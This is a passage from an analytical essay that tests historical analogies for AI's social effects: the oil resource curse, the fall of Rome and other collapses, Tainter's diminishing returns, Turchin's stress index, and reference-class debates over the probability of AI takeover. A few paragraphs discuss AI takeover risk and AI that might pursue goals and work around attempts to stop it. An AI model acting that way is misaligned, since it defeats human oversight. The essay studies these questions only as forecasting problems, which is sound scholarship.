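Countries that depend on oil may differ from others in lasting ways. A weak government that cannot collect ordinary taxes or foster other industries will depend heavily on oil, and it might have been undemocratic even without oil. To address this, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) used data going back to 1800 to follow each country over time and test whether it became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil or minerals. They also compared how its level of democracy changed with the changes in countries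 in the same region that lacked such resources. They found no sign that resources made countries less democratic, and many of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

There is a hint of this in Ross's own article. He reports in a footnote that oil was no longer significant when he used fixed effects, a method that removes the permanent differences between countries and leaves only changes within each one. Dependence on oil often changes slowly, so his 27 years of data may have been too few for such a test, but Haber and Menaldo had much longer records.

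Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data. They concede that there may have been no curse before the 1970s, but they find a pronounced one from about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies took most of the oil profits until governments in developing countries gained control of them in the 1970s. A test that assumes the relationship stayed the same for two centuries would average the two periods together.

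The change of ownership was a real event that should matter under Ross's theory, so there is less reason to suspect that he chose the period to fit the theory. The political scientist Ranjit Lall later filled in the missing data statistically and also found a negative effect only after the nationalisations. He says his results agree with those of a study by Kristopher Ramsay, which tried to isolate the effect of oil income.

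Menaldo continued to argue in *The Institutions Curse* (2016) that weak institutions lead countries to depend on resources, and the debate continues. The best-supported version of the curse is now fairly narrow. It covers the period since about 1980 and countries where the government controls the income, and it mainly concerns whether dictatorships become democracies. Drago and Laine are worried about existing democracies, where the evidence is less alarming. They themselves cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with fairly high levels of democracy did not.

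*The resource curse revisited* (The Monkey Cage, 2011) defends the resource curse theory as an account of how resource income can distort politics, though it doesn't always do so. This is a sensible way to describe the past, but predicting anything about AI requires saying when the distortion occurs. The history of individual oil states offers some clues.

### Norway and Equatorial Guinea

When companies found oil off Norway's coast in the late 1960s, the country had been a stable democracy since 1905. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, adds that it had a competent bureaucracy, little corruption and a press that scrutinised both. Norway saved much of the oil income in a public fund, which by 2025 held over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

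Equatorial Guinea became a dictatorship soon after independence in 1968, and Teodoro Obiang seized power from his uncle in 1979. Large-scale oil production began only in the 1990s, so oil enriched an existing dictator rather than destroying a democracy. It gave Obiang more money than he could have raised from a very poor population, and his circle kept most of it. Infant mortality fell from 263 per thousand births in 1971 to 109 in 2010, which was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

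In both countries, the institutions that existed before the oil decided who got the money. But they don't explain everything, because dictatorships differ too. Oman had about the same resource income per person as Equatorial Guinea and also had one autocrat for decades, but its child mortality fell from 159 per thousand to 9 over the same period. Drago and Laine take these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's ruler faced a serious rebellion in the south in the 1960s and 1970s. Omanis gained hospitals and schools but not much political power, so the third and fourth steps of Drago and Laine's argument don't always go together.

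Drago and Laine also cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, where most people are extremely poor despite $24 trillion worth of minerals. Those minerals are untapped, which weakens the example because the government receives no income from them. By Drago and Laine's own figures, Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining and Norway gets about 30% from oil, so two countries with similar dependence on resources have turned out very differently.

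Norway is a reassuring example for rich democracies that expect large revenues from AI, but its institutions were never tested in the way theirs might be. Oil did not replace Norwegian teachers, nurses or engineers. They kept working, and their taxes supplied much of the rest of the government's revenue, so the state still needed them. Nobody knows whether Norway's institutions would have held up if these workers had become economically useless.

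### Comparing AI with oil, link by link

The intelligence curse is a mechanism claim, so it needs evidence that its conditions hold for AI as well as for oil.

| Link | Oil states | AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the income? | Mostly the state, since the 1970s | Mostly private companies in a few countries | Different |
| Can the state tax it? | Yes, since a few large producers supply most of it and oil fields can't move | A few large companies could supply much of it, though they can move profits abroad | Similar where the companies are based, different elsewhere |
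| Does labour lose its value? | Partly: the state neglects people's skills, but they could still do useful work | Completely, if AI does most jobs better and more cheaply | Open |
| Do voters already hold power? | Rarely | Yes in the United States and Europe, no in China | Different in democracies |
| Does the state still need soldiers and officials? | Yes | Perhaps far fewer | Open |

If Andersen and Ross are right, ownership is an important difference between AI and oil in these states. Private companies own the leading AI systems, much as foreign companies took most of the profits from oil before the 1970s, when oil may not have harmed democracy. A government could change this by nationalising the companies or taxing them very heavily. Until then, the more likely danger is that the companies gain power over the government, which the research on oil states covers less. Most countries have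 no leading AI company and would buy AI from abroad while losing the taxes they now collect on wages. They would be more like oil importers, so the resource curse is not a good guide to their problems.

AI could be far worse than oil in its effect on the value of labour. Ross found that countries with more people in industry were more democratic, and he cites the argument that skilled workers can bargain with elites. Oil may stop a country from developing a skilled workforce, although his evidence for this was weak. AI could take bargaining power away from workers who already have it, which no oil state has done to a whole population.

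But voters can keep some power without working. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly do no paid work, yet pensions are usually the largest item of social spending, in part because pensioners vote. They also have working relatives, and workers support pensions because they expect to retire. A population in which almost nobody worked would lack those allies but would still have most of the votes. People could also use their votes earlier to tax AI companies, while taxes on wages still provided most government revenue.

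A majority can enforce its decisions only if soldiers and officials carry them out, and this may be the most important of the open links. Drago and Laine support it with a precedent older than oil. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite with chariots could dominate the battlefield. When iron made it possible to arm many ordinary men, power spread more widely. Autonomous weapons might reverse this, because a ruler who had them would depend on fewer people's obedience. For the same reason, Drago and Laine doubt that rulers with AI would have to buy off rebels as Oman's did. The precedent is only an illustration, but one can check its relevance by tracking how many people a government needs to police a city, run an election or collect taxes.

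### Labour's share, the tax base and schools

Three statistics that governments already publish bear on the first three steps. The levels below are approximate.

| Measure | Recent level | For the curse | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | 52% worldwide in 2024, according to the International Labour Organization | It falls by five points or more in a decade, fastest in industries that use AI most | It holds steady even after AI does a large part of paid work |
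| Share of tax raised from wages | Half in the average OECD country in 2022, counting personal income tax and social security contributions | It falls towards a third while taxes on companies grow | It stays near half even after AI does a large part of paid work |
| Public spending on education | 4% of GDP worldwide in the early 2020s | Spending per pupil falls after the tax base has shifted | Spending per pupil keeps rising after the tax base has shifted |

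Only about a fifth of American firms use AI, so we shouldn't expect it to have moved any of these figures much yet. Labour's share of world income has fallen by one to two percentage points since 2004, mostly before the first popular chatbots, so a continued decline at that pace would be weak evidence of an effect from AI. The tax figure slightly overstates how much revenue comes from wages, since people also pay income tax on pensions and investments. Education spending is better measured per pupil than as a share of GDP, because the share would fall if AI made GDP grow quickly or if there were fewer children, even without a cut in spending per pupil.

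Drago and Laine propose a simpler test. They say we will know the curse is taking hold when countries' revenues look more like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or Congo than like the OECD average. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. But Norway fails this test even though its people aren't suffering from the curse, so the test can only show that a country is exposed to it.

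The order of events is more informative. If the mechanism is right, the tax base should shift first, and public services and political rights should then decline most in the countries where it shifted most. A decline in rights alone would be poor evidence. Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties around the world, counted 2024 as the nineteenth consecutive year of decline, a run that began long before AI could have contributed. The curse would also be in doubt if several countries came to raise most of their revenue from AI companies and still had competitive elections and well-funded schools ten years later.

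## The fall of Rome and other collapses

Oil states often treat their people badly, but many are stable. Writers who compare the present with ancient Rome worry instead that the state itself will fail. They think rich, unequal and tightly connected societies are more fragile than they look, and that AI will strain them further.

Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, makes a broad version of this argument in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He calls states and empires "Goliaths" because one group dominates the rest through its ability to inflict violence. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's November 2025 profile of Kemp, describes the three "fuels" from which Kemp thinks Goliaths grow: resources that rulers can easily see, store and seize (such as grain), weapons that a few people can monopolise, and land that is hard to leave. As inequality rises, elites compete for status and take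 more from everyone else. A rebellion or drought can then bring down a state that could once have survived it.

### What Kemp says about AI

AI is one of several threats in Kemp's account. His main claims about it are:

- Data is now a lootable resource, autonomous drones are weapons a few can monopolise, and mass surveillance makes it harder than ever to escape a state's control.
- AI belongs with nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change among the dangers that could end global society. Its developers muse about whether it could wipe out humanity while they lobby against regulation.
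- One plausible future is a "Silicon Goliath", in which algorithmic systems crush democracy and freedom.
- Without stronger checks, AI is more likely to accelerate problems than to solve them. He said this at an event in April 2026, according to Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* (2026), and proposed that juries of citizens, briefed by experts, should have a say in decisions now left to companies.

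None of these claims includes a date or a number, and they point to two different futures. States that rely on AI might collapse, which would fit the curse. But a state that could detect every conspiracy and block every exit might last much longer than Rome did, because AI would have closed off the usual ways in which Goliaths fall. Such a state would be a Silicon Goliath, which also fits the theory, so it is hard to say what result would count against the theory.

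In almost every historical case Kemp describes, signs of inequality increased before the decline. At Çatalhöyük, a settlement in Turkey founded about 9,000 years ago, economists estimate that inequality doubled within three centuries, and people abandoned the site a few centuries later. But to know whether inequality makes collapse more likely, we also need to count the unequal societies that lasted. Bangladesh Post's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), a reprint of a BBC article by Kemp, cites a calculation that the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the way to the theoretical maximum of wealth inequality. But Rome had also been very unequal in its most successful centuries.

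### What ended, and for whom

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) also counts a drastic, lasting fall in population over a wide area. The Black Death, which killed up to half of Europe's people, would count as a collapse under Diamond's definition but not Tainter's, because the kingdoms survived.

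Rome is a difficult case under any definition. The last western emperor lost his throne in 476, but the eastern half of the empire lasted until 1453. Some historians, following Peter Brown, describe the end of the western empire as a slow transformation in which the church, the Latin language and many local landowners survived. Bryan Ward-Perkins disagrees, mostly on archaeological grounds. Good pottery and tiled roofs became rare in much of the West, and people in Britain stopped using the potter's wheel.

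Kemp thinks collapse often benefited ordinary people. By the end of the western empire, its inhabitants were eight centimetres shorter than expected from earlier trends, and people around the Mediterranean grew taller again after the empire declined. He adds that in Somalia overall mortality fell by 24% and extreme poverty by 20% in the decade after the government collapsed in 1991.

This evidence is compatible with Ward-Perkins's, because people can eat better while owning fewer manufactured goods. But it mostly describes the survivors. If half the population dies and the other half gets more land and meat, average health improves even though half of the original population gained nothing. The Somali comparison similarly leaves out a 1992 famine that killed more than 200,000 people.

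Kemp expects the next collapse to be more harmful. The abstract for NDIAS's *EHUM Talk* (2023) says that collapses have usually been good for most people but that this is set to change. Roman farmers still knew how to grow food after the empire fell, whereas most people now depend on supply chains they could not replace, and some governments have nuclear weapons. AI would make this worse if organisations forgot how to deliver food or process payments without it. The fall of Rome adds no support to that part of the argument, which needs evidence about supply chains and hospitals.

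### Two hundred and ten explanations

In *Der Fall Roms* (1984), the German historian Alexander Demandt collected 210 causes that writers had proposed for Rome's fall. They include the Huns, Christianity, lead poisoning, gout and public baths, as well as both centralisation and decentralisation, and both capitalism and communism.

With so many causes available, anyone can find one that resembles the present. If each of the 210 causes had only a 2% chance of having a plausible counterpart today, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.98²¹⁰, or about 99%. A writer who notices that Rome had an overgrown bureaucracy and that AI may produce one too therefore learns almost nothing about how likely collapse is.

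Comparison with the eastern empire helps to narrow the list of possible causes. The East had the same religion and similar laws and officials, but it outlived the western empire by almost a thousand years. The historian A. H. M. Jones argued in 1964 that internal weaknesses common to both halves could not by themselves explain why the West fell so much earlier. He gave more weight to the West's longer exposed frontier.

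The Late Bronze Age collapse has fewer explanations than the fall of Rome, but they give a modern reader different things to worry about. Around 1200 BC the Hittite Empire and the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell, along with trading cities such as Ugarit on the Syrian coast. Egypt and Assyria survived, though weakened.

| Explanation | Some of the evidence | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
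| Invaders from the sea | Egyptian inscriptions and letters from Ugarit describe attacks by ship | Watch for attackers who use AI |
| Drought | Tree rings from Anatolia show three very dry years from 1198 to 1196 BC | Very little |
| Earthquakes | Several Greek sites have damaged walls | Very little |
| New ways of fighting | New types of sword spread, which infantry could use against chariots | Cheap AI weapons might defeat expensive armies |
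| Failure of a trading network | Palaces depended on distant supplies of copper and tin | Services that rely on the same few AI systems might fail together |

The archaeologist Eric Cline combines most of these in *1177 B.C.*, arguing that several disasters struck societies that depended on one another. He may well be right, but an explanation with many causes is hard to apply elsewhere, because nobody knows how many of those causes have to be present.

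### Tainter's falling returns

Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) offers a single mechanism for collapse. Societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists, soldiers and infrastructure, which he calls complexity. They tend to choose the easiest solutions first, so each addition brings a smaller benefit than the last. Eventually a society uses a lot of its resources for very little extra protection, and has few left when something goes wrong.

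Conquest enriched Rome at first. After the Romans seized the treasury of Macedonia in 167 BC, they stopped taxing their own citizens. Annexing Pergamon about 35 years later doubled the state's budget. But Rome eventually ran out of rich neighbours, and it still had to garrison what it had taken. Emperors cut the silver content of the coinage from nearly 100% under Augustus to less than 5% by about AD 270. Their successors enlarged the army and raised taxes, until some farmers abandoned their land and had little reason to defend the empire.

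A simple formula, which is not Tainter's own, shows what AI might change. Let *C* be the amount of complexity, *c* the cost of each unit, and *k* a number that measures how useful complexity is. The net benefit is

*k*√*C* − *cC*.

This is greatest when *C* = *k*²/4*c*², and it falls to zero at four times that level. If AI doubled *k*, by making each official or engineer twice as useful, society could support four times as much complexity before further additions did harm. If AI instead led to more monitoring, auditing and cyber-defence without raising *k*, a society already past the peak would move closer to zero.

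Either could happen. For example, AI could help a planning office decide applications in half the time. It could also let every neighbour file a forty-page objection with little effort, so that the office needed AI just to read them all. Both sides would then spend more on computing, and the town would get no more houses.

Tainter's theory predicts what should follow from each effect but not which effect will be larger, so anyone who applies it to AI needs separate evidence. Governments could publish the full cost of each tax filing processed or court case decided, including computing and the correction of errors. If AI is raising returns, that cost should fall without a large increase in new cases. Tainter and two colleagues tried a similar measure for research and found that American patents per inventor fell by about a fifth between 1974 and 2005. A sustained recovery would suggest that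 AI was helping, unless it was just producing more trivial patents.

The theory also has a weakness as history, because nobody measured Rome's returns on complexity before it fell. A historian who already knows that an empire collapsed can easily conclude that its returns were too low. Tainter also argued that a state can collapse only where no strong neighbour is ready to take it over. On his view, a modern collapse would probably have to be global, which has never happened.

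### Do states age?

One way to avoid relying on the story of a single collapse is to study many states. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues, 2023) uses survival analysis, a method from medicine and engineering. It measures what share of the states that reached a given age ended soon afterwards.

A state's risk of ending might rise with age, as a person's risk of dying does. It might instead stay constant, as an earlier study of 42 empires had found, with an empire as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. The risk might also fall with age. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on societal collapse, describes Nassim Taleb's idea that human projects age in reverse, because each year they survive is a sign of robustness.

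Scheffer and his team analysed 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800 and, separately, 291 from Seshat, a databank compiled by historians and archaeologists. In both sets, a state's risk of ending rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then levelled off. The pattern remained when they excluded dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023), a press release from the Santa Fe Institute, contrasts this with human ageing, in which an adult's risk of death doubles every six to seven years.

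But the data include events that most people would not call collapses. The 324 states come from a larger dataset that Kemp assembled. Kemp (2024) explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that an end date can mark the destruction of a society, a coup that changed the dynasty or the Roman Republic's change into an empire. CSER, Kemp's research centre, warns that the data do not separate these. The distinction matters because a state can survive a great deal of turmoil among its rulers. Forty-three of 69 Roman rulers died violently, according to a study cited in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, and most of those deaths did not end the state.

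How Kemp chose states may also have produced some of the ageing. The selection included only states whose institutions could function without relying on a ruler's charisma. Many short-lived states probably failed that requirement or left too few records, and leaving them out would make young states look safer than they were. This could explain a low risk in the first few decades, though probably not a rise that lasts two centuries. If weak states fall early and leave unusually sturdy survivors, average risk could also level off even while each survivor grew more fragile.

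Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, complexity, inequality and exploitative institutions as possible causes, but their method cannot separate them. The study therefore doesn't show that AI would shorten a state's life by increasing inequality. If the result applied to modern states, it would mean a 250-year-old republic runs a higher risk than a young one, with or without AI.

Researchers could make the same method more useful by using Seshat's records of each society's weapons to test whether states were more likely to end in the fifty years after iron weapons, cavalry or gunpowder reached them. If they were, and the effect was strongest in older states, that would be some evidence that a powerful new technology is especially dangerous to an old state.

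### Turchin's forecast of unrest

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* offers a mechanism for the two-century timescale. In its simulation, states that form after a crisis last about 200 years before they have more would-be rulers than positions for them. The agreement in timing is suggestive, but the simulation assumes this cause of collapse, which comes from structural-demographic theory. The sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed the theory, and Peter Turchin developed it further.

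The theory attributes unrest to struggling workers, competition among elites and a weakening state. In 2010 Turchin used it to forecast, in the journal *Nature*, that the next decade would probably bring growing instability to the United States and western Europe. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, describe the model and judge how the forecast turned out. They multiply three quantities to get a Political Stress Indicator:

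| Part | Formula | Meaning of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Popular distress | (1/*w*) × *U* × *A* | *w*: the average wage divided by GDP per person; *U*: the share of people living in cities; *A*: the share aged 20 to 29 |
| Elite competition | *e* / (*ε* × *s*) | *e*: elites as a share of the population; *ε*: average elite income divided by GDP per person; *s*: government employees as a share of the population |
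| State weakness | *D* × (1 − *T*) | *D*: national debt divided by GDP; *T*: the share of people who trust the government |

They counted riots and peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least about 100 people in an archive whose records of internal conflict begin in 1919. Both became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States and Britain after 2010. The rises were similar in France, Italy and Spain. The data ended in 2018, before the American protests and riots of 2020.

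Turchin deserves credit for this forecast, since predictions of doom generally have a poor record. He published it in advance, when unrest in these countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years and extending the trend would have meant predicting further calm.

But the forecast was loose. "Growing instability" does not specify a measure or a minimum increase, and Turchin and Korotayev chose riots and demonstrations for their retrospective after the decade was nearly over. Turchin published the details of the American model in 2013, and other researchers published the British one in 2017. France, Italy and Spain still had no full model when Turchin and Korotayev declared success. Most of the increase was in peaceful protest, whereas the theory was built to explain revolutions and civil wars.

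He might also have been lucky. Unrest had fallen so low by 2010 that it had much more room to rise than to fall. Suppose the chance of a rise was 90% if the theory was right and 50% if it was wrong. The forecast's success would then raise someone's confidence in the theory from 50% to 64%. The five countries shouldn't count as five separate successes, because a common cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of smartphones and social media, could have affected them all. Turchin and Korotayev call the trends after 2010 "remarkably similar" across countries. That similarity fits a shared shock at least as well as pressures that had built up separately in each country, and their index leaves out influences from abroad.

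A harder test would be to calculate the index for thirty countries in advance and then check whether those with the highest scores had the most unrest. It would also help if someone other than the forecaster assessed the forecast.

### Putting AI into the stress index

The comparison with Rome gives no definite prediction about AI. Turchin's forecast could have turned out wrong, but it was not about AI, so its success is little evidence about AI either. Its mechanism might still apply to AI, because AI could change several of the quantities in his index.

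Suppose AI raises GDP per person by 20% while wages and the national debt stay the same. Relative wages then fall, which increases popular distress by 20%. The debt is smaller relative to GDP, and this cancels the increase exactly. The remaining effect is on elites. In the model they share whatever workers do not receive, so *ε* = (1 − *λw*)/*e*, where *λ* is the proportion of the population that works. Substituting this gives

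elite competition = *e*² / (*s* × (1 − *λw*)).

*λw* is labour's share of GDP. If it starts at 50%, it falls to 42%, leaving elites more to divide, and the whole index drops by 14%. The model therefore implies that an AI boom would at first make a country calmer, even if workers got none of the gains.

This fall would not last, because the model also assumes that low relative wages draw more people into the elite, and the formula squares elite numbers. If *e* grew by more than 8%, the index would rise above where it started. AI could also reduce the number of official posts that people compete for. If it replaced a fifth of government employees, *s* would fall by a fifth and the index would rise by 25%.

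These percentages come from a formula whose details nobody has tested. The forecast was a test only of whether unrest rose with the index, so a 25% rise in the index does not mean 25% more riots. In Turchin's model, elites draw their incomes from a shared surplus. An AI boom might give most of that surplus to a few company owners while lawyers and managers lost their jobs, and the formula would not show this because it uses average elite income.

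The calculation does at least show what to measure. A researcher could publish the index for countries where AI is spreading at different speeds and predict how many riots and demonstrations each will have by 2035. If unrest rose just as much in countries where relative wages and government employment had barely changed, AI's effect on those two factors would not explain the rise.

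## Choosing among rival analogies, and how forecasts from them have fared

The conquest of Mexico, the electric motor and the fall of Rome suggest different futures for AI. Anyone forecasting AI's future from history has to choose among the analogies, combine them or do without them. Matthew Barnett, who criticised the comparisons with conquest and with gorillas, would mostly do without them.

### Whether to argue from analogies at all

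Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, lists ten analogies for AI from well-known researchers and writers, including an alien species, an engineered virus and the Terminator. He thinks people use such analogies in place of a model. Someone who hears that AI is like an alien comes away with a detailed picture of how AI systems will behave, but no reason to believe it.

Barnett also thinks people choose analogies selectively. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, compared training an AI system to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and attack you when it grows up. He asks why she didn't pick a golden retriever. Either comparison can show that an outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. He says people who worry about AI readily criticise comparisons with toasters or Google Maps but rarely hold the alarming ones to the same standard.

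One reader answered that the retriever is less representative than the chimpanzee, since people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species. Barnett replied that developers select AI systems for good behaviour, whereas nobody breeds chimpanzees for it. By then they were discussing whether training works like breeding, which researchers can study without using either analogy.

Barnett accepts the use of analogies to explain or illustrate an idea, but he finds them weak as arguments unless the writer has searched for every relevant example and counted the outcomes.

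David Manheim, replying to Barnett, objected that without analogies as evidence there is nothing better to use. The systems don't exist yet, so Barnett is also describing his expectations, which he calls a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". Manheim considers this a less direct form of reasoning by analogy. Others went further and cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who holds that nobody can think about anything without analogies. This may be true without contradicting Barnett's main point, because he objects only to using analogies as evidence.

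A better reply is that an explicit analogy at least exposes its assumptions. Barnett had written that AIs would be "born directly into our society" and would fill human-shaped roles. A critic pointed out that this makes readers think of children, who mostly grow up harmless. If Barnett had said that AI will be like our children, readers could have asked in what respects. Barnett replied that he had meant the passage as a picture rather than an argument, and he added a note saying so. The exchange supports both of them, because readers easily mistake an image for an argument, and a comparison is harder to challenge when nobody has stated it.

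Another reader rejected the question of whether AI is more like an alien or a pet, arguing that an analogy works when it makes one specific point, as when physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings. AI systems might resemble aliens in having goals that nobody chose, and pets in that people decide which ones to keep. This reply seems the most useful, and it fits the earlier finding that electricity is a good guide to how companies sell AI but a poor guide to its effect on jobs. Chris Leong made a practical suggestion, which is to pair each analogy with a plausible rival and say where AI lies between them. Kohler's *Analysis of key AI analogies* warns that relying on a single analogy leads to blind spots and overconfidence.

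One commenter proposed treating analogies as weak evidence, ranked below both reference classes and models. Under this proposal, people may answer an analogy with a counter-analogy, but they should do so briefly and then discuss how each case resembles or differs from AI.

This is a good rule for running a debate, but a bad model shouldn't be ranked higher just because it is a model. Ben Landau-Taylor, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), gives the example of Cotra's 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. The report relied on comparisons with biological intelligence. To simplify the analysis, it also assumed a path to AI that Cotra herself called relatively unrealistic. A model like this can contain an analogy in its most important step, where readers are less likely to notice it.

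### Which class does AI belong to?

A reference class is the set of past cases with which we group a new one. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, defines reference class forecasting as estimating an event's probability from how often similar events occurred in similar situations. If 12 of 40 comparable railways opened on time, a planner would give the next one a 30% chance of doing so. After a correction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo added that people sometimes use the term for mere analogies, and that a real reference class must meet a much higher standard.

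It is hard to meet that standard for AI takeover, because several classes seem reasonable and they give very different answers:

| Reference class | Record | A critic's reason to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that transformed the economy | None has taken control from people | None had goals |
| Meetings of unequal societies | The weaker side often lost control | The weaker side hadn't built the stronger one |
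| Human species that met *Homo sapiens* | All the others are extinct | There are few cases, and their causes are disputed |
| Animals that people have bred | None has taken control | The breeders were always more capable |
| Predictions of technological doom | None has come true | Nobody could record one that came true in full |

Forecasters call the resulting argument "reference class tennis", because each side keeps returning the other's class with one of its own.

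Forecasters in tournaments regularly have to choose among several reference classes, and they often do well. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for running large tournaments of this kind, thinks even unusual events belong to some class. When people wondered whether Greece would leave the euro, for example, they could look at failed negotiations, countries that had left international agreements, or forced changes of currency. But *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, argues that extinction caused by AI is far less like past events than anything Tetlock studied. Tournament forecasters also find out fairly soon whether their choice of class worked, but people who choose a class for AI takeover have never had that feedback.

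Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collects many reference classes instead of defending one. For each, he looks for a benchmark for the probability of human extinction, or of AI capturing the resources available to humanity. He also has to decide whether a class gives a risk per year or a single risk for the whole transition. The choice matters because a 0.1% risk adds up to about 7% over 75 years if it applies every year rather than once.

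Combining the classes requires weights. Suppose one class implies a 1% chance of takeover and another implies 50%. Someone who gives the first class nine times as much weight arrives at 5.9%, and someone who weights them equally arrives at 25.5%. Counting more carefully would help much less than agreeing on the weights. If the first class implied 2%, for example, the lower answer would rise only to 6.8%. The weights depend on whether AI systems will have goals and who will be able to correct them, so choosing weights requires answering the questions that the classes were supposed to avoid.

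### Predictions of doom that failed

The last row of the table is now a popular argument for staying calm. Landau-Taylor starts the record after the First World War, when politicians and writers across the West expected new weapons to destroy civilisation. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. Later generations expected radioactive fallout to cover the Earth, then a nuclear winter. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) argued that industry would run out of resources and poison the world.

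He finds a similar pattern each time. Specialists describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then write a vivid scenario, with weaker assumptions, in which this happens within a decade or two. Campaigners and journalists leave out the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, usually even though no one has refuted the original argument.

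Landau-Taylor doesn't think this settles the question of AI. He says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and he accepts that technology's power to destroy has grown since 1918. He objects to the leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon".

Some of the failures on his list are also less clear than they look. The forecasts of fallout and nuclear winter were about what would follow a large nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. He does cite evidence against the nuclear winter models, such as smoke from the Gulf War's oil fires, which did not rise as predicted. This is a good reason to doubt the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the forecast failed. The best-known predictions of AI doom are also conditional. They concern what happens after someone builds a system far more capable than people, so they can't fail before then.

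Other warnings did not come true partly because people acted on them. By Landau-Taylor's own account, wealthy countries made industry clean up its waste in the 1970s, at considerable expense. The clean rivers that followed don't show that doing nothing would have been safe.

Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilisation but right that bombers would destroy cities. A Londoner who believed him in 1932 would have been better prepared for the next decade than one who expected no war. Ehrlich's forecast of famine failed much more clearly, because it had a date and a scale, and nothing close to it happened in the 1970s.

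Even if every case counted as a failure, the record wouldn't make the risk negligible. Under a simple rule from the mathematician Laplace, the chance of success after *n* trials without one is 1/(*n* + 2). Eight failed predictions of doom would leave the ninth with a 10% chance of coming true, and 26 would leave the next with 3.6%. The rule assumes that we knew nothing beforehand about how often such predictions come true, and most people would start from a lower figure. But anyone who relies only on the record would need a great many failures to conclude that the risk is very small.

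Garfinkel, who criticised the evidence for accelerating growth, has made a subtler version of the argument. He notes that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. If we give each new risk a 10% chance of disaster when we first hear of it, we should expect to dismiss about nine in ten if we could fully understand them all. We dismiss many of the risks that are easy to study, so the ones that still worry us are mostly those nobody has managed to settle either way. This may well describe AI, which suggests that part of the concern comes from the difficulty of the subject. But the difficulty isn't evidence of safety either, and we should still give a risk that nobody can analyse a 10% chance of disaster.

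### "But AI is different"

People who fear an AI takeover usually answer that AI differs in kind from smog or bombs, because it could pursue goals and work around attempts to stop it. In May 2026 one critic complained that nothing could refute this answer, because superintelligence is by definition outside every sample of past cases and any practical obstacle disappears if one assumes enough intelligence. The critic added that, since nobody has specified the system, defenders of the answer can say it differs from each precedent in exactly the way they need, and can dismiss the behaviour of existing systems because those aren't the ones they fear. The critic thinks this explains how people who know the same facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%.

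The critic also points out that historians disagree about what ended slavery, despite having full archives. We should therefore expect to do even worse at predicting an unprecedented system from general arguments.

The complaint is fair when someone uses "AI is different" to dismiss all history. But some differences are specific enough to check. For example, the argument that AI will spread faster than electricity because it can do research would fail if measurements showed no speed-up in research. One reply to the critic said that the history of technology may be a good guide to how quickly firms adopt AI, but that it would be odd to conclude that AI can't do all mental work because the telephone couldn't.

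Reassuring writers also use real differences to set aside unwelcome analogies, as when they say AI is unlike a conquering army because people design it. The argument that warnings of catastrophe can be discounted because earlier ones failed is similarly hard to refute, since it would appear correct until a catastrophe occurred. Disagreements among historians make confident predictions of safety look as weak as confident predictions of doom.

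### What nobody survives to record

If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to count it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Anyone who looks back on history sees that humanity has survived, whether the dangers were small or people were extremely lucky.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. If humanity went through ten dangerous episodes, each with a 50% risk of extinction, it would survive all ten about once in a thousand times. If each carried a 1% risk, it would survive about nine times in ten. Survival therefore seems to favour the lower risk by a factor of more than 900. Believers in the anthropic shadow reply that nobody could have observed any other outcome, so the true factor is 1. Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival is evidence. His view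 seems more convincing, because someone who thought in 1950 that nuclear war would probably kill everyone by 2000 should have become less sure of it on reaching 2000.

Even if the anthropic shadow is real, it covers only disasters that leave no witnesses, so it explains fewer failed forecasts than people sometimes hope. It can't explain Ehrlich's mistake, because a famine that killed a billion people in the 1970s would have left several billion to write about it.

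It also affects the history of particular societies less, because their neighbours and descendants can keep records. Spanish friars and Nahua writers both described the fall of Tenochtitlan. We are likely to undercount the societies that disappeared before anyone who could write met them.

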